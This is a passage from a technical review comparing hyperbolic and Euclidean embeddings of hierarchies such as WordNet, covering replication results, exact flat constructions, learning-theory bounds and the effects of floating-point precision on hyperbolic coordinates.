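where ‖v‖ is the length under the Lorentzian inner product. In the 2018 version each update flips the sign of the gradient's time-like component, removes the part that points off the surface, and follows this path downhill. The new point lies on the hyperboloid by construction, so the method needs neither the straight-line approximation nor the projection.

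Nickel and Kiela reported large gains in low dimensions from using the Lorentz model instead of the Poincaré model. On WordNet's nouns, mean average precision (MAP) rose from 0.118 to 0.305 in two dimensions, from 0.828 to 0.923 in five and from 0.865 to 0.928 in ten. The ten-dimensional Lorentz embedding also scored higher than a 200-dimensional Poincaré embedding. On MeSH, a medical thesaurus of 28,470 terms, MAP in ten dimensions rose only from 0.794 to 0.799.

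The Poincaré and Lorentz models describe the same space, so any gain from using the Lorentz model has to come from better training. Bansal and Benton reran the noun experiment with the released code, and most of the gain disappeared. In ten dimensions, the Poincaré model scored 0.887 and the Lorentz model 0.886. They suspect the 2018 result reflects a more thorough search for good training settings. Nickel and Kiela say they tuned both methods over identical settings, which leaves the difference unexplained. Neither pair repeated the two-dimensional case, where the gain was largest. The Lorentz model has become popular anyway, and *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* gives numerical stability as the reason.

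The 2018 paper also replaced yes-or-no pairs with graded similarities, on the assumption that general items resemble more things than specific ones do. The method used the number of emails between Enron staff to place chief executives and presidents near the centre of a disc and traders near the rim. It also recovered language families such as Celtic and Romance from shared word origins in 103 Indo-European languages, with several ancient languages closer to the centre. These are two-dimensional illustrations, but they show that the method can find a hierarchy without being given a tree, which a direct construction can't do.

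### Training compared with direct construction

When the tree is known, training an embedding can work much worse than constructing one directly from the tree. In two dimensions, Nickel and Kiela's trained Lorentz embedding got a MAP of 0.305 on WordNet, while De Sa and colleagues' construction got 0.989. The scores are not strictly comparable, because De Sa and colleagues count a node's neighbours in the hypernym graph, while Nickel and Kiela count all its ancestors. Still, the construction shows that the plane has room for an almost perfect arrangement, which gradient descent did not find.

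Nickel and Kiela blame local minima, arrangements that any small change makes worse. In two dimensions, a misplaced branch has to pass through its neighbours to reach its proper place, while extra dimensions let it go around them. De Sa and colleagues also note that the gradient of the hyperbolic distance grows without limit as two points approach each other, which makes training harder. They recommend training on the squared distance, which avoids this singularity, and treating the tree's overall scale as a learned parameter.

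However, the construction needs almost 500 bits for each number in two dimensions, though 32 bits are enough in ten. *Compact Geometric Representations of Hierarchies* (2026) finds a similar contrast in a retrieval task on WordNet, where its constructed embedding is exactly right in 152 dimensions and a learned one reaches 92.3% recall in 64.

### Learning from raw text

Ordinary text doesn't list hypernyms, so word-embedding methods learn from which words occur near one another, in the hope that general words appear near a wider variety of other words. Dhingra and colleagues applied the loss above to a graph of such co-occurrences from a text of 17 million words. A word's distance from the origin mostly tracked its rarity, with a correlation of 0.77. "Dog" was nearer the origin than "bulldogs", as it should be, but it was also nearer than "dogs", which is no more specific.

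The hyperbolic embeddings scored at most 0.259 on HyperLex. Skip-gram, a standard Euclidean method that learns to predict a word's neighbours, scored at most 0.140, but simply comparing word frequencies gives 0.279. The hyperbolic embeddings were worse than skip-gram at judging whether two words are similar, scoring 0.455 against 0.689 in 100 dimensions.

In *Skip-gram Word Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space*, Leimeister and Wilson (2018) adapted skip-gram to the hyperboloid and trained it on 498 million words of Wikipedia. They replaced the usual inner product with the Lorentzian one plus a constant. In 20 dimensions, the hyperbolic version scored higher than the Euclidean one on WordSim-353, a standard similarity test (0.616 against 0.542). In 100 dimensions it scored slightly lower (0.685 against 0.699), and on analogies such as "Paris is to France as Berlin is to what?" it got 36% right,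 against 55%. They found no advantage comparable to the one Nickel and Kiela had reported for trees.

Tifrea and colleagues had more success with GloVe, which fits word vectors to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts. Their version fits −h(d) plus a constant for each word, where d is the hyperbolic distance between two words and h is a function they choose. With 100 numbers per word and 1.4 billion words of text, their best models scored higher than Euclidean GloVe on word similarity and analogy tests. The gains depend partly on h. With h(d) = cosh² d, the WordSim score was 0.62, compared with 0.59 for Euclidean GloVe. With h(d) = d², which is closer to the original method, it was 0.58, although the score for rare words still improved.

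To avoid relying on distance from the origin, "Poincaré GloVe: Hyperbolic Word Embeddings" gave each word a position in 50 hyperbolic planes and converted each position into a bell curve, whose width represents generality. The method used frequent and rare words to find which direction in each plane was more general. It scored 0.341 on HyperLex, about level with the best earlier text-only method (0.345). With 800 general and specific words from WordNet as a guide, it scored 0.421, still below the 0.512 of the embedding trained on WordNet itself.

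A better source of evidence helped more than a better geometry. In 1992 Marti Hearst proposed searching text for phrases like "animals such as big cats", which state a hypernym directly. Le, Roller and colleagues collected 431,000 distinct pairs this way in *Inferring Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora via Hyperbolic Embeddings*. The pairs are incomplete and sometimes absurd. For example, one chain runs from area to spot to commercial to promotion and back to area. Even so, just counting how often each pair occurs gives a score of 0.62 on HyperLex.

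Le and colleagues embedded this graph in 20 Lorentz dimensions, using entailment cones (regions that should contain a concept's hyponyms) instead of a symmetric distance. Their HyperLex score was 0.59, a little below the raw counts, but they had the best results on seven of nine benchmarks. The clearest gain was in inferring missing links. For example, the phrases never linked "male horse" to "equine", but the model inferred the link through "horse". For missing links of this kind among WordNet's animals, the mean rank was 4.4, against 11.2 for the best non-hyperbolic method, a matrix factorisation. Without a Euclidean version of the cones in the comparison, we can't separate the effect of curvature from that of a directional loss.

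### Use and rivals in 2025 and 2026

The 2017 method is now a routine tool. *Clinical semantics for lung cancer prediction* (2025) uses it to embed SNOMED, a hierarchy of clinical terms, in 3 to 100 dimensions. *Semantic Level of Detail for Knowledge Graphs* (2026) starts from a ten-dimensional Poincaré embedding of the WordNet nouns and looks for natural levels of abstraction in it.

Results still vary a great deal with the training. *Intrinsic Associative Memory on Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) trained ten-dimensional Lorentz embeddings on the same nouns and got a mean rank of 477 on hidden relations, whereas Nickel and Kiela reported about 4 for link prediction. The tests differ in detail, but the 2026 runs also used fewer sampled pairs, 60 million each compared with about 1.1 billion in Bansal and Benton's.

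Other geometries have now been tested on the same benchmarks. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) represents each concept as a subspace instead of a point. It scores higher on reconstruction than the ten-dimensional Poincaré and Lorentz embeddings and reaches 0.683 on HyperLex, but it uses 64 or 128 dimensions. *The Geometry of Meaning* (2025) places nouns in a spacetime and retrieves every hypernym correctly, after keeping only one chain of hypernyms per noun. This drops the extra chains of the roughly 21,500 nouns that have more than one. The paper warns against comparing its results directly with the hyperbolic scores.

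## Do enough Euclidean dimensions remove the need for curvature?

According to Nickel and Kiela's 2017 paper, adding Euclidean dimensions does not remove the need for curvature. Even with 200 dimensions, their Euclidean embeddings of WordNet's nouns reached a reconstruction MAP of only 0.168, about a fifth of the hyperbolic score. Later papers often cited these numbers, but Bansal and Benton got a very different answer when they reran the experiment in 2021 with the released code.

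### The replication

Bansal and Benton trained every model for 1,500 passes through the data, with 50 negative samples per pair, and chose the learning rate separately for each geometry.

| Dimensions | Euclidean MAP, 2017 | Euclidean MAP, rerun | Poincaré MAP, rerun | Euclidean mean rank, rerun | Poincaré mean rank, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.856 | 3,646 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 0.045 | 0.887 | 1,455 | 5.6 |
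| 20 | 0.087 | 0.112 | 0.891 | 244 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 0.140 | 0.889 | 0.893 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 0.162 | 0.917 | 0.892 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.168 | 0.922 | 0.893 | 1.5 | 4.9 |

In 50 dimensions, Euclidean and Poincaré embeddings have nearly the same MAP, averaging 0.892 and 0.894 over three random starts. The Euclidean embeddings already have the better mean rank there, and from 100 dimensions on they are better on both measures. Lorentz embeddings stay within 0.02 of the Poincaré ones throughout. The only published scores higher than all of these are Nickel and Kiela's 0.923 and 0.928 for Lorentz embeddings in five and ten dimensions, which the rerun did not reproduce.

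Hyperbolic embeddings perform far better than Euclidean ones in 20 dimensions or fewer. Bansal and Benton tested nothing between 20 and 50 dimensions, so the dimension at which Euclidean embeddings catch up is unknown. It may depend on tuning, since they chose the Euclidean learning rate in 20 dimensions, where the Euclidean model was failing.

### Why the published baseline was so low

Nickel and Kiela replied on GitHub that they had regularised the Euclidean vectors in 2017, but that the released code doesn't because it works better without regularisation. They had not given details of the regularisation when the replication appeared. Bansal and Benton suspected that the original code had kept the vectors inside a ball of radius 1, which the Poincaré model requires but Euclidean space does not.

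They tested this by imposing the limit. In 50, 100 and 200 dimensions, the mean ranks were 1,276, 1,184 and 1,159, against published values of 1,281, 1,187 and 1,157. In 100 dimensions, MAP was 0.383 with a ball of radius 2 and 0.923 with radius 5, as good as with no limit. An ordinary penalty on long vectors did not hurt the results at any of three strengths. The mean ranks match closely enough to make the explanation very likely, though the original authors never confirmed it.

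A small ball hurts the Euclidean embeddings because the loss function gives each noun a weight of e^(−d), where d is its distance from the noun in question. No two points in a flat unit ball are more than 2 apart, so an unrelated noun always has a weight of at least 0.135, compared with 1 at distance zero. Ten such nouns together outweigh a related noun placed perfectly. The Poincaré ball also has a radius of 1 in its coordinates, but the code lets points reach a hyperbolic distance of about 12 from the centre, so two of them can be 24 apart. The 2017 comparison therefore varied the size of the space as well as its curvature.

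### Hidden links

The replication covers reconstruction only. Nickel and Kiela had not released the link-prediction code or the list of hidden pairs, so Bansal and Benton did not repeat that test. The published Euclidean scores for link prediction, which *Hyperbolic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reprints, rise from 0.024 in five dimensions to 0.49 in 200, while the Poincaré scores stay above 0.82. Oddly, the 200-dimensional Euclidean model scored higher on pairs it had not seen (0.49) than it did when it had trained on all of them (0.168). If the same limit on length affected the link-prediction baseline, that baseline is unreliable too.

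The closest later test uses WN18RR, a set of 40,943 WordNet entries joined by eleven relations. A model has to complete statements such as "the hypernym of owl is …". The missing facts are direct links, so chaining known links helps much less than in the 2017 test. *Hyperbolic Geometry is Not Necessary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares RotH, which represents each relation as a rotation and shifts in the Poincaré ball, with RotE, its Euclidean counterpart. In 32 dimensions, the right answer was among the first ten guesses 55.3% of the time for RotH and 52.9% for RotE. On the hypernym relation alone, the scores were 25.0% for RotH and 24.2% for RotE. RotE was clearly weaker below 32 dimensions but did well above 32.

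Wang and colleagues then replaced RotH's curved addition with a rescaled flat one,

x ⊕ y = α(x + y) / (1 + ⟨x, y⟩),

where ⟨x, y⟩ is the ordinary inner product and α is a learned number for each relation. This model, RotL, scored 55.0% overall and 24.7% on hypernyms, with about half of RotH's training time. A two-layer version scored 55.4% and 25.4%. They conclude that RotH's advantage comes largely from the way it rescales vectors. The evidence is decent, but the flat formula is a simplified hyperbolic one and agrees with it exactly when x = y and both scale parameters are 1, so the separation from hyperbolic geometry is not complete.

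### An exact flat embedding under squared distance

Training results depend on what gradient descent finds, which is a separate question from what flat space can hold. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) answer the second question with a short construction in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. They wanted to explain why probes of BERT, an early language model from Google, could recover the structure of sentences from squared distances.

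Put the root at zero and give every link its own direction, perpendicular to all the others and of length 1. Each node then goes at the sum of the directions on its path from the root. A tree with seven nodes has six links, so it needs six dimensions:

| Concept | To bird | To mammal | To owl | To parrot | To dog | To cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bird | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
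| mammal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| owl | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| parrot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The path from owl to dog has four links, and their rows differ by 1 in four places, so by Pythagoras the squared distance is 4. The squared distance equals the number of links for all 21 pairs, and the same argument works for any tree of n nodes in n − 1 dimensions. This is the earlier encoding with one coordinate per concept, except that it omits the root's coordinate, which is the same for every concept.

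The construction also works when links have different lengths, with a step of √w for a link of length w. *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings* (2016) uses this for evolutionary trees, and *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) uses it for the decision trees used in prediction. Coenen and colleagues prove that no power p < 2 works for all trees, because a star with enough leaves has no embedding in which distances raised to the power p equal the tree distances.

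Squaring does not change the order of distances, so the construction keeps rankings exact, and MAP and mean rank are the same whether or not the distances are squared. The ordinary distances in the table are not proportional to the tree distances, however, because they are their square roots. Owl and dog are 2 apart instead of 4, and the distortion is 2. For nouns 38 links apart, twice the depth of WordNet, the distortion would be about 6.2. The embeddings behind Matoušek's theorem have far lower distortion for very large trees.

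Any n points in hyperbolic space can be mapped to a Euclidean space of at most n − 1 dimensions so that the squared Euclidean distances equal the hyperbolic distances. This follows from a theorem that Faraut and Harzallah proved in 1974. *Graph Embedding with Shifted Inner Product Similarity and Its Improved Approximation Capability* (Okuno, Kim and Shimodaira, 2019) draws on that theorem. Some Euclidean embedding can therefore match any ranking by distance that a hyperbolic embedding achieves. The open questions are how many dimensions that embedding needs and whether training can find it.

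The WordNet test, however, measures whether hypernym pairs are closer together than other pairs, which is not quite the same as matching tree distances. In the tree, owl is as close to parrot as to animal, but only animal is its hypernym. With nearly one dimension per noun, flat space can also pass this test, by placing all hypernym pairs at distance 1 and all other pairs very slightly further apart. That works for any list of pairs, including a random one, so a perfect reconstruction score in tens of thousands of dimensions would not be evidence of hierarchy.

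### Nearly perpendicular directions

WordNet's nouns would need about 82,000 dimensions for exactly perpendicular links. Directions that are only nearly perpendicular are much cheaper, because a space of d dimensions has room for a number of them that grows exponentially with d. Coenen and colleagues draw each link's direction at random. The squared distance between two nodes m links apart then averages m, with a standard deviation of m√(2/d). (The formula printed in their paper contains a slip.)

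The typical error in distance is 20% in 50 dimensions and 3% in 2,048. For a tree of WordNet's size, the worst of the 3.4 billion pairs in 2,048 dimensions will be off by roughly 20%. Even with that error, every direct link is shorter than every path of two links, but the distances are not accurate enough to tell 19 links from 20.

*Hierarchical Retrieval* (You, Jayaram and colleagues, 2025) uses random directions to find ancestors specifically. Each noun gets two vectors. Its "document" vector is a random direction, and its "query" vector is the normalised sum of the document vectors of the noun and all its ancestors. Owl's query vector then has an inner product well above zero with bird's document vector, but close to zero with parrot's. Using two vectors also makes the relation one-way, whereas distance is symmetric. The paper proves that a dimension of order s log n is enough for n nouns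 with at most s ancestors each. The constant in the proof is over a million, so the experiments are more informative about the dimension needed in practice.

The vectors in those experiments were learned from ten million sampled pairs of WordNet nouns. Recall, the share of true ancestors found, was 43.0% in 16 dimensions, 61.8% in 32 and 71.4% in 64. Distant ancestors caused most of the errors. In 16 dimensions, the model found 63% of immediate hypernyms but 1% of ancestors eight levels up. A second round of training that favoured distant pairs raised recall to 60.1% in 16 dimensions, 87.3% in 32 and 92.3% in 64.

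You and colleagues also trained a hyperbolic version in 16 dimensions, which reached 45.4%. Curvature added 2.4 points, compared with 17 from the extra round of training. They did not try that extra round on the hyperbolic vectors, whose recall peaked early and then fell for nearby ancestors, so better tuning might have helped them. Even so, the 2.4-point gap is far smaller than the one Bansal and Benton found in 10 and 20 dimensions. The scores are not directly comparable, but how pairs are scored seems to matter at least as much as curvature. The test pairs came from the same sampling as the training pairs, so this too tests storage, not generalisation.

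### Learning from few samples

Rawal and Vishwanath accept the replication but argue in *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning* that reconstruction is the wrong test. They ask how hard it is to learn something new about a hierarchy once it has been embedded.

Take a tree of depth R in which every node has m children, and place its mᴿ leaves in a flat ball of radius B with k dimensions. Divide the ball into small boxes. If there are fewer boxes than subtrees at half depth, some box must contain leaves from two different subtrees. These leaves are at least R links apart in the tree but almost coincide in the embedding. A predictor that has to output +1 for one and −1 for the other must change very quickly between them. Its steepness, the largest change in output per unit of distance, has to be at least of order

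(1/B) · exp( R ln m / 2k ).

In hyperbolic space, Sarkar's construction separates sibling subtrees by a margin that does not shrink with depth, so a predictor of fixed steepness is enough to tell them apart.

The second half of the argument concerns how many examples a learner needs to discover one hidden path from the root of a tree to a leaf. Each example consists of a level chosen at random, a leaf below the hidden path's node just above that level, and a noisy label for whether the leaf lies under the correct child. For a tree of depth R with m children per node, Rawal and Vishwanath prove that order mR log m examples are necessary with any representation and sufficient with a hyperbolic one. With 10 children and depth 15, that is about 345 times a constant that depends on the noise. For Euclidean embeddings in balls of fixed size, they derive a number that grows exponentially with depth.

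The dimension k divides the exponent, and this decides how far the result reaches. For the same tree, with its 10¹⁵ leaves:

| Dimensions | Exponent | Factor in the steepness bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6 | about 5,600 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 2,048 | 0.008 | 1.008 |

At the width of a language model, the bound is too weak to be useful. A constant described as absolute in the proof also grows like √k, where k is the number of dimensions, which weakens the bound further. Since mᴿ is the number of leaves, the exponent for a taxonomy of WordNet's size is at most 11.3/(2k), which is below 1 from six dimensions on. The theorem therefore doesn't even explain why Euclidean training failed in 20 dimensions.

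With enough dimensions, the required steepness no longer grows exponentially with depth. Shrinking the perpendicular-link embedding by a factor of √R makes it fit in a ball of radius 1. Leaves at least R links apart in the tree are then still at least 1 apart, and a steepness of 2 separates them at any depth.

The comparison of sample sizes is also flawed because it applies a different argument to each geometry. The method that succeeds with order mR log m examples sorts them by level and by the child each leaf falls under, then picks the child with the highest average label. It uses no distances, so it works with any representation that gives different leaves different vectors, including flat ones. The exponential number for flat space comes from the difficulty of learning an arbitrary function of limited steepness. That task also takes exponentially many examples in hyperbolic space, because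 the leaves are a fixed distance apart and a function of fixed steepness can label them in every possible way. The geometries do still differ in how steep the function must be when there are very few dimensions.

Another theorem in the paper holds whatever the curvature or other geometry of the features. A tree with N leaves has N − 1 independent contrasts, each of which compares the branches below one node. A linear readout from k features can capture, on average, at most a fraction k/(N − 1) of them, or 2.6% with 80,000 leaves and 2,048 features. Rawal and Vishwanath extend the limit to deep networks with a narrow layer, but this does not follow, because a non-linear readout can in principle recover any contrast from a single number that is different for every leaf.

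### Memory, generalisation and depth

Saving memory is the best remaining argument for curvature. Embedding WordNet's nouns takes 0.4 million numbers with five hyperbolic coordinates per noun and 4.1 million with 50 Euclidean ones, at a similar MAP. This saving matters for a very large standalone taxonomy, but much less inside a language model, whose vectors have thousands of dimensions for other reasons.

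Some of the saving in dimensions may also be possible without curvature. Okuno and colleagues embedded WordNet's 4,027 animal nouns and measured how often a related pair ranks above an unrelated one. With two numbers per noun, Poincaré distance scored 0.840 and squared Euclidean distance 0.792. A third method scored 0.963 using one number as a coordinate and the other as a bias, which raises or lowers all of a noun's scores at once and can act as a measure of generality. With 20 numbers per noun, all three methods scored between 0.983 and 0.987. This ranking measure is more lenient than MAP. The result also reflects training as much as capacity, since Sarkar's construction shows that the hyperbolic plane could do far better than 0.840.

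You et al. object that hyperbolic space lacks fast methods for finding nearest neighbours in large collections. But in the Lorentz model, distance increases as the Lorentzian inner product ⟨x, y⟩ decreases. Flipping the sign of one coordinate of the query therefore turns the search into an ordinary search for the largest inner product, which existing software does well.

The case that hyperbolic embeddings generalise better from few examples is weak. *Generalization Error Bound for Hyperbolic Ordinal Embedding* (2021) warned that hyperbolic space has so much room that an embedding may fit noise, and its bound on the error grows exponentially with the radius of the embedding. Suzuki, Nitanda and colleagues (2023), in *Tight and fast generalization error bound of graph embedding in metric space*, reduced that growth to a polynomial. In their example, a tree has 156 nodes and a quarter of the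 training labels are wrong. Their theorem guarantees that the hyperbolic plane beats the Euclidean plane from 1.19 billion samples on, whereas the earlier bound required more than 10⁷². The tree has only 12,090 pairs of nodes, so 1.19 billion samples would cover each pair nearly 100,000 times on average. The theorem gives only a sufficient number, so hyperbolic embeddings may well need far fewer samples. But it doesn't show that they learn better from few examples, and it doesn't cover Euclidean spaces of 50 or 100 dimensions.

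Another attraction of hyperbolic embeddings is that distance from the origin can be read as depth, but flat space can provide this too. In the embedding with perpendicular links, a node's squared length is exactly its depth: 0 for animal, 1 for bird and 2 for owl. In trained Poincaré embeddings of WordNet, the correlation between length and rank in the hierarchy was below 0.6. Neither geometry guarantees that depth can be read from length unless the training enforces it.

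Curvature still makes shortest paths pass near common ancestors, which extra flat dimensions cannot do. In the hyperbolic plane, the shortest path between two points in perpendicular directions from the root comes within 0.88 of the root, however far out the points are. In the flat embedding, the midpoint between two leaves at depth h in different main branches is at squared distance h/2 from the root, so it moves further away as the tree gets deeper. Ranking scores such as MAP do not measure this difference, but it matters when interpolating between two concepts to find what they have in common.

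## What does computer arithmetic do to hyperbolic coordinates?

The memory an embedding takes depends on how many bits each coordinate needs, as well as on the number of coordinates. In hyperbolic space, points farther from the origin need more bits per coordinate, so an embedding with few coordinates can still take a lot of storage. This weakens the best remaining argument for curvature, which was that it saves memory.

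### Distance costs bits

De Sa and colleagues use a counting argument to find how many bits the coordinates need. With b bits, a computer can distinguish at most 2ᵇ points. Suppose every point within distance d of the origin must lie within ε of a storable point. Balls of radius ε around the storable points must then cover the ball of radius d, which takes at least V(d)/V(ε) of them, where V(r) is the volume of a ball of radius r. In flat n-dimensional space this ratio is (d/ε)ⁿ, so n log₂(d/ε) bits are enough, up to a constant. In hyperbolic space the volume grows exponentially with the radius, so the number of bits grows in proportion to d itself.

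By this count, storing a point's position to an accuracy of 0.1 within a radius of 100 takes 20 bits in the flat plane and 151 in the hyperbolic plane. Doubling the radius adds 2 bits in the flat plane and 144 in the hyperbolic plane.

With b bits, no coordinate system can separate all the points on a circle whose radius is more than some fixed multiple of b. Polar coordinates can store the distance from the center in few digits, but the angle needs more and more digits as the circles get longer. They still came out best when *Numerical Aspects of Hyperbolic Geometry* (Celińska-Kopczyńska and Kopczyński, 2024) compared many coordinate systems in two and three dimensions.

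### The edge of the Poincaré ball

A point at distance d from the centre of the Poincaré ball has 1 − ‖x‖ ≈ 2e^(−d), so representing its norm takes another 1.44 binary digits for each further unit of distance. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number p of significant binary digits. The 64-bit format has 53, the 32-bit format has 24, and bfloat16, a 16-bit format often used to train large neural networks, has 8. With p digits, the largest number below 1 is 1 − 2^(−p), and a point with that norm is at distance ln(2^(p+1) − 1).

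| Format | Gap just below 1 | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 37.4 |
| 32-bit | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 17.3 |
| bfloat16 | 0.0039 | 6.2 |

The last two positions before the edge are 0.7 apart in every format, so the usable radius is a little smaller. Points much further out round to the edge itself, where the distance formula divides by zero and produces infinities or "NaN" (not a number), which can spread through the rest of the calculation.

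Nickel and Kiela's safety margin of 0.00001, which caps the radius at 12.2, works in the two longer formats but has no effect in bfloat16, where 0.99999 rounds to 1.

Even a binary tree with 19 levels needs more room than this. To guarantee a distortion of at most 2, Sarkar's construction uses links 2.6 units long, which puts the deepest nodes up to 45 units from the root. Guaranteeing 1.1 takes links 14.2 units long and a radius of about 265.

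### Long paths cost more than many children

De Sa and colleagues show that the construction in the plane needs on the order of (ℓ/ε) log deg_max bits per coordinate to reach a distortion of 1 + ε, where ℓ is the number of links in the tree's longest path and deg_max is the largest number of links at any node.

They also prove that some trees need this many bits in any embedding in the hyperbolic plane. Their example is a root with deg_max chains hanging from it. Two of the chains must leave the root at most 2π/deg_max apart in angle. The direct route between the first nodes of these two chains is nearly as long as the route through the root only if the nodes are at a distance of order (1/ε) log deg_max from the root. Since all links need roughly the same length, the end of a chain with m links is about m times that far from the root.

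Their figures for ε = 0.1 show the effect of long paths. A family tree of mosses with 344 nodes needs 2,361 bits per coordinate, nearly as many as the 2,877 needed for their version of WordNet, which has 74,374 nodes. The moss tree's most connected node has only 16 links, compared with 404 in WordNet, but the moss tree has a path of 30 links.

Embedding WordNet in two dimensions takes 495 bits at ε = 1, which guarantees only that distortion is at most 2. At 1.44 bits per unit, 495 bits correspond to a radius of about 340, and 2,877 bits to about 2,000. The shorter links at the smaller radius are enough to rank a node's neighbours correctly in a tree, and MAP measures only that ranking.

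The bits needed per coordinate fall roughly in proportion to 1/r as the number of dimensions r grows, but only until the required link length stops falling, at about seven dimensions for WordNet. The 32 bits that De Sa and colleagues report for WordNet in ten dimensions are too few for the same distortion guarantee. Their formula still requires links nearly 5 units long in seven dimensions for a distortion of 2, which gives a radius of about 70, whereas 32 bits can represent points only out to a radius of about 23 in the ball.

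### Poincaré and Lorentz coordinates in training

The Lorentz model has no edge, but its coordinates grow exponentially. At distance 19 the time-like coordinate x₀ is about 10⁸ and its square about 10¹⁶, so 64-bit arithmetic loses the 1 in x₀² − 1. The computed value of ⟨x, x⟩ is then 0 instead of −1, and the program can no longer check that the point lies on the hyperboloid. *The Numerical Stability of Hyperbolic Representation Learning* (Mishne, Wan and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives the Lorentz model a radius of 19, half the 38 it gives the Poincaré ball. The 38 includes points that round to the last position before the ball's edge. The same calculation gives the Lorentz model a radius of about 9 in 32-bit arithmetic and 3 in bfloat16.

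They call the Lorentz limit soft because the coordinates stay finite and the program can keep calculating with them, though the results may be poor. According to an error formula that Yu and De Sa proved in *Numerically Accurate Hyperbolic Embeddings Using Tiling-Based Models* (2019), storing a point in 64-bit Lorentz coordinates can shift it by about 2 units at distance 19 and by more than 20 at distance 30.

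Mishne and colleagues find the Lorentz model better for gradient descent, although in exact arithmetic both models would take identical steps. Near the edge of the ball, where ‖x‖ = 1 − δ, the rescaling factor in Riemannian gradient descent is about δ². At δ = 10⁻⁸, which is again a distance of 19, the step is around 10⁻¹⁶ and rounding erases it, a form of the vanishing-gradient problem. In the Lorentz model the step is of order δ relative to the coordinates, so rounding doesn't erase it until much further out. By this argument, the ball can represent points at distances between 19 and 38, but gradient descent cannot move them.

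The argument relies on the ordinary gradient staying bounded. But it can grow like 1/δ near the edge if the loss depends on hyperbolic distances, as Nickel and Kiela's does. This growth cancels one factor of δ, so training can continue well beyond 19.

The experiments do not settle the matter either. Mishne and colleagues embedded two small trees in the hyperbolic plane. The Poincaré embeddings were about 5 units across, compared with more than 10 for the Lorentz ones. The worst-case distortions for the two trees were 4.1 and 7.1 with the Poincaré model, and 2.5 and 3.3 with the Lorentz model. They conclude that the Poincaré model tends to get stuck. But points within 5 units of one another are far short of distance 19, so something else probably kept them from spreading farther apart.

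The replication of Nickel and Kiela left open whether the Lorentz model really trains better in two dimensions. Yu and De Sa's 2019 experiments suggest that it does. On WordNet's nouns, the MAP was 0.382 with Lorentz coordinates and 0.124 with Poincaré ones, a larger gap than Nickel and Kiela originally reported. In ten dimensions the Poincaré model was slightly ahead, with 0.876 against 0.865, so the advantage seems confined to very few dimensions.

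### Storing flat vectors instead

Mishne and colleagues propose storing an ordinary Euclidean vector z for each point and applying the exponential map only when a calculation needs the hyperbolic position. They halve z before applying the ball's map, so the length of z equals the point's distance from the origin. A point at distance 100 has a vector of length 100, which any format can hold, and standard gradient descent can train it. The exponential map removes one of the two factors of δ, so the updates shrink like δ instead of δ². On the two small trees, this Euclidean parametrisation gave the lowest worst-case distortions, 2.3 and 2.7.

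The paper's claim that its vectors z can represent any point without numerical limits is too strong, because the direction of z still has only 53 binary digits in 64-bit arithmetic. At radius 100, two points whose directions differ by 2⁻⁵³ of a radian are about 125 units apart, and typical coordinates cannot represent anything between them. Mishne and colleagues also acknowledge that computing distances from these vectors can still fail.

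### Tilings and sums of floats

If a flat plane is divided into unit squares, two whole numbers can identify a point's square and two floating-point numbers can give its position inside. The rounding error then depends only on the position within the square. Yu and De Sa do the same in the hyperbolic plane, using tiles of equal hyperbolic size. A 3 × 3 matrix of whole numbers identifies each tile, and since computers can multiply such matrices exactly, the error stays bounded at any distance from the origin. The whole numbers need more digits as the distance grows, so the counting argument still applies.

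This method compressed a two-dimensional embedding of WordNet from 372 MB to about 7 MB. Part of the saving comes from general-purpose compression, which also reduces the Poincaré version to 81 MB at the same accuracy. On WordNet's nouns, training with tiles in two dimensions achieved a MAP of 0.413, compared with 0.382 for the Lorentz model.

Tilings have two main drawbacks. Graphics processors do not support the large whole numbers that tilings use, and regular tilings of this kind do not exist in six or more dimensions. For higher dimensions, Yu and De Sa use several hyperbolic planes side by side or a less regular tiling made of cubes.

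Yu and De Sa's later paper, *Representing Hyperbolic Space Accurately using Multi-Component Floats*, avoids large whole numbers by storing each coordinate as a sum of several ordinary floating-point numbers. For example, 2³⁰⁰ + 2⁻³⁰⁰ needs only two such numbers, while writing out every binary digit takes at least 601 bits. The paper combines this method with the half-space model, a third coordinate system for hyperbolic space, in which one coordinate shrinks towards 0 at the edge. Floating-point numbers are far denser near 0 than near 1, so even with ordinary numbers the half-space model can represent more distant points than the ball model can. Its average storage error rises sharply at a distance of about 55 with ordinary numbers and about 125 with two components.

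One pass through WordNet's nouns, embedded in ten dimensions with 128 pairs per update, took 9 seconds with Lorentz coordinates, 20 with the ordinary half-space model, 68 with two components and 177 with tiles. The tiles had to run on a conventional processor. With 32 pairs per update, tiles were faster than two components.

The extra precision improved the embeddings only slightly. In two dimensions, MAP was 0.156 for the Lorentz model, 0.233 for the ordinary half-space model, 0.234 for tiles and 0.244 for two components. Most of the gain over the Lorentz model therefore came from changing coordinates. Training settings evidently matter too, since the Lorentz score was 0.382 in the 2019 paper. In ten dimensions, all the methods tested scored within 0.001 of one another. Precision is not the main reason trained embeddings in the plane fall so far short of direct constructions.

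Precision matters much more for constructed embeddings. *Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space* changes the construction of De Sa and colleagues in two ways. It maximises the angle between each child of a node and that child's nearest neighbour, which allows shorter links, and it stores each coordinate as a sum of floats that graphics processors can handle. For the moss tree in ten dimensions with 64-bit numbers, better spreading alone cut the worst-case distortion from 122 to 9.42. With 417 bits of precision per coordinate, stored as eight 64-bit numbers, the distortion fell to 1.06. The reachable radius grows only in proportion to the number of floats per coordinate, so a tree with paths twice as long needs about twice the memory per coordinate.

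### Staying near the centre

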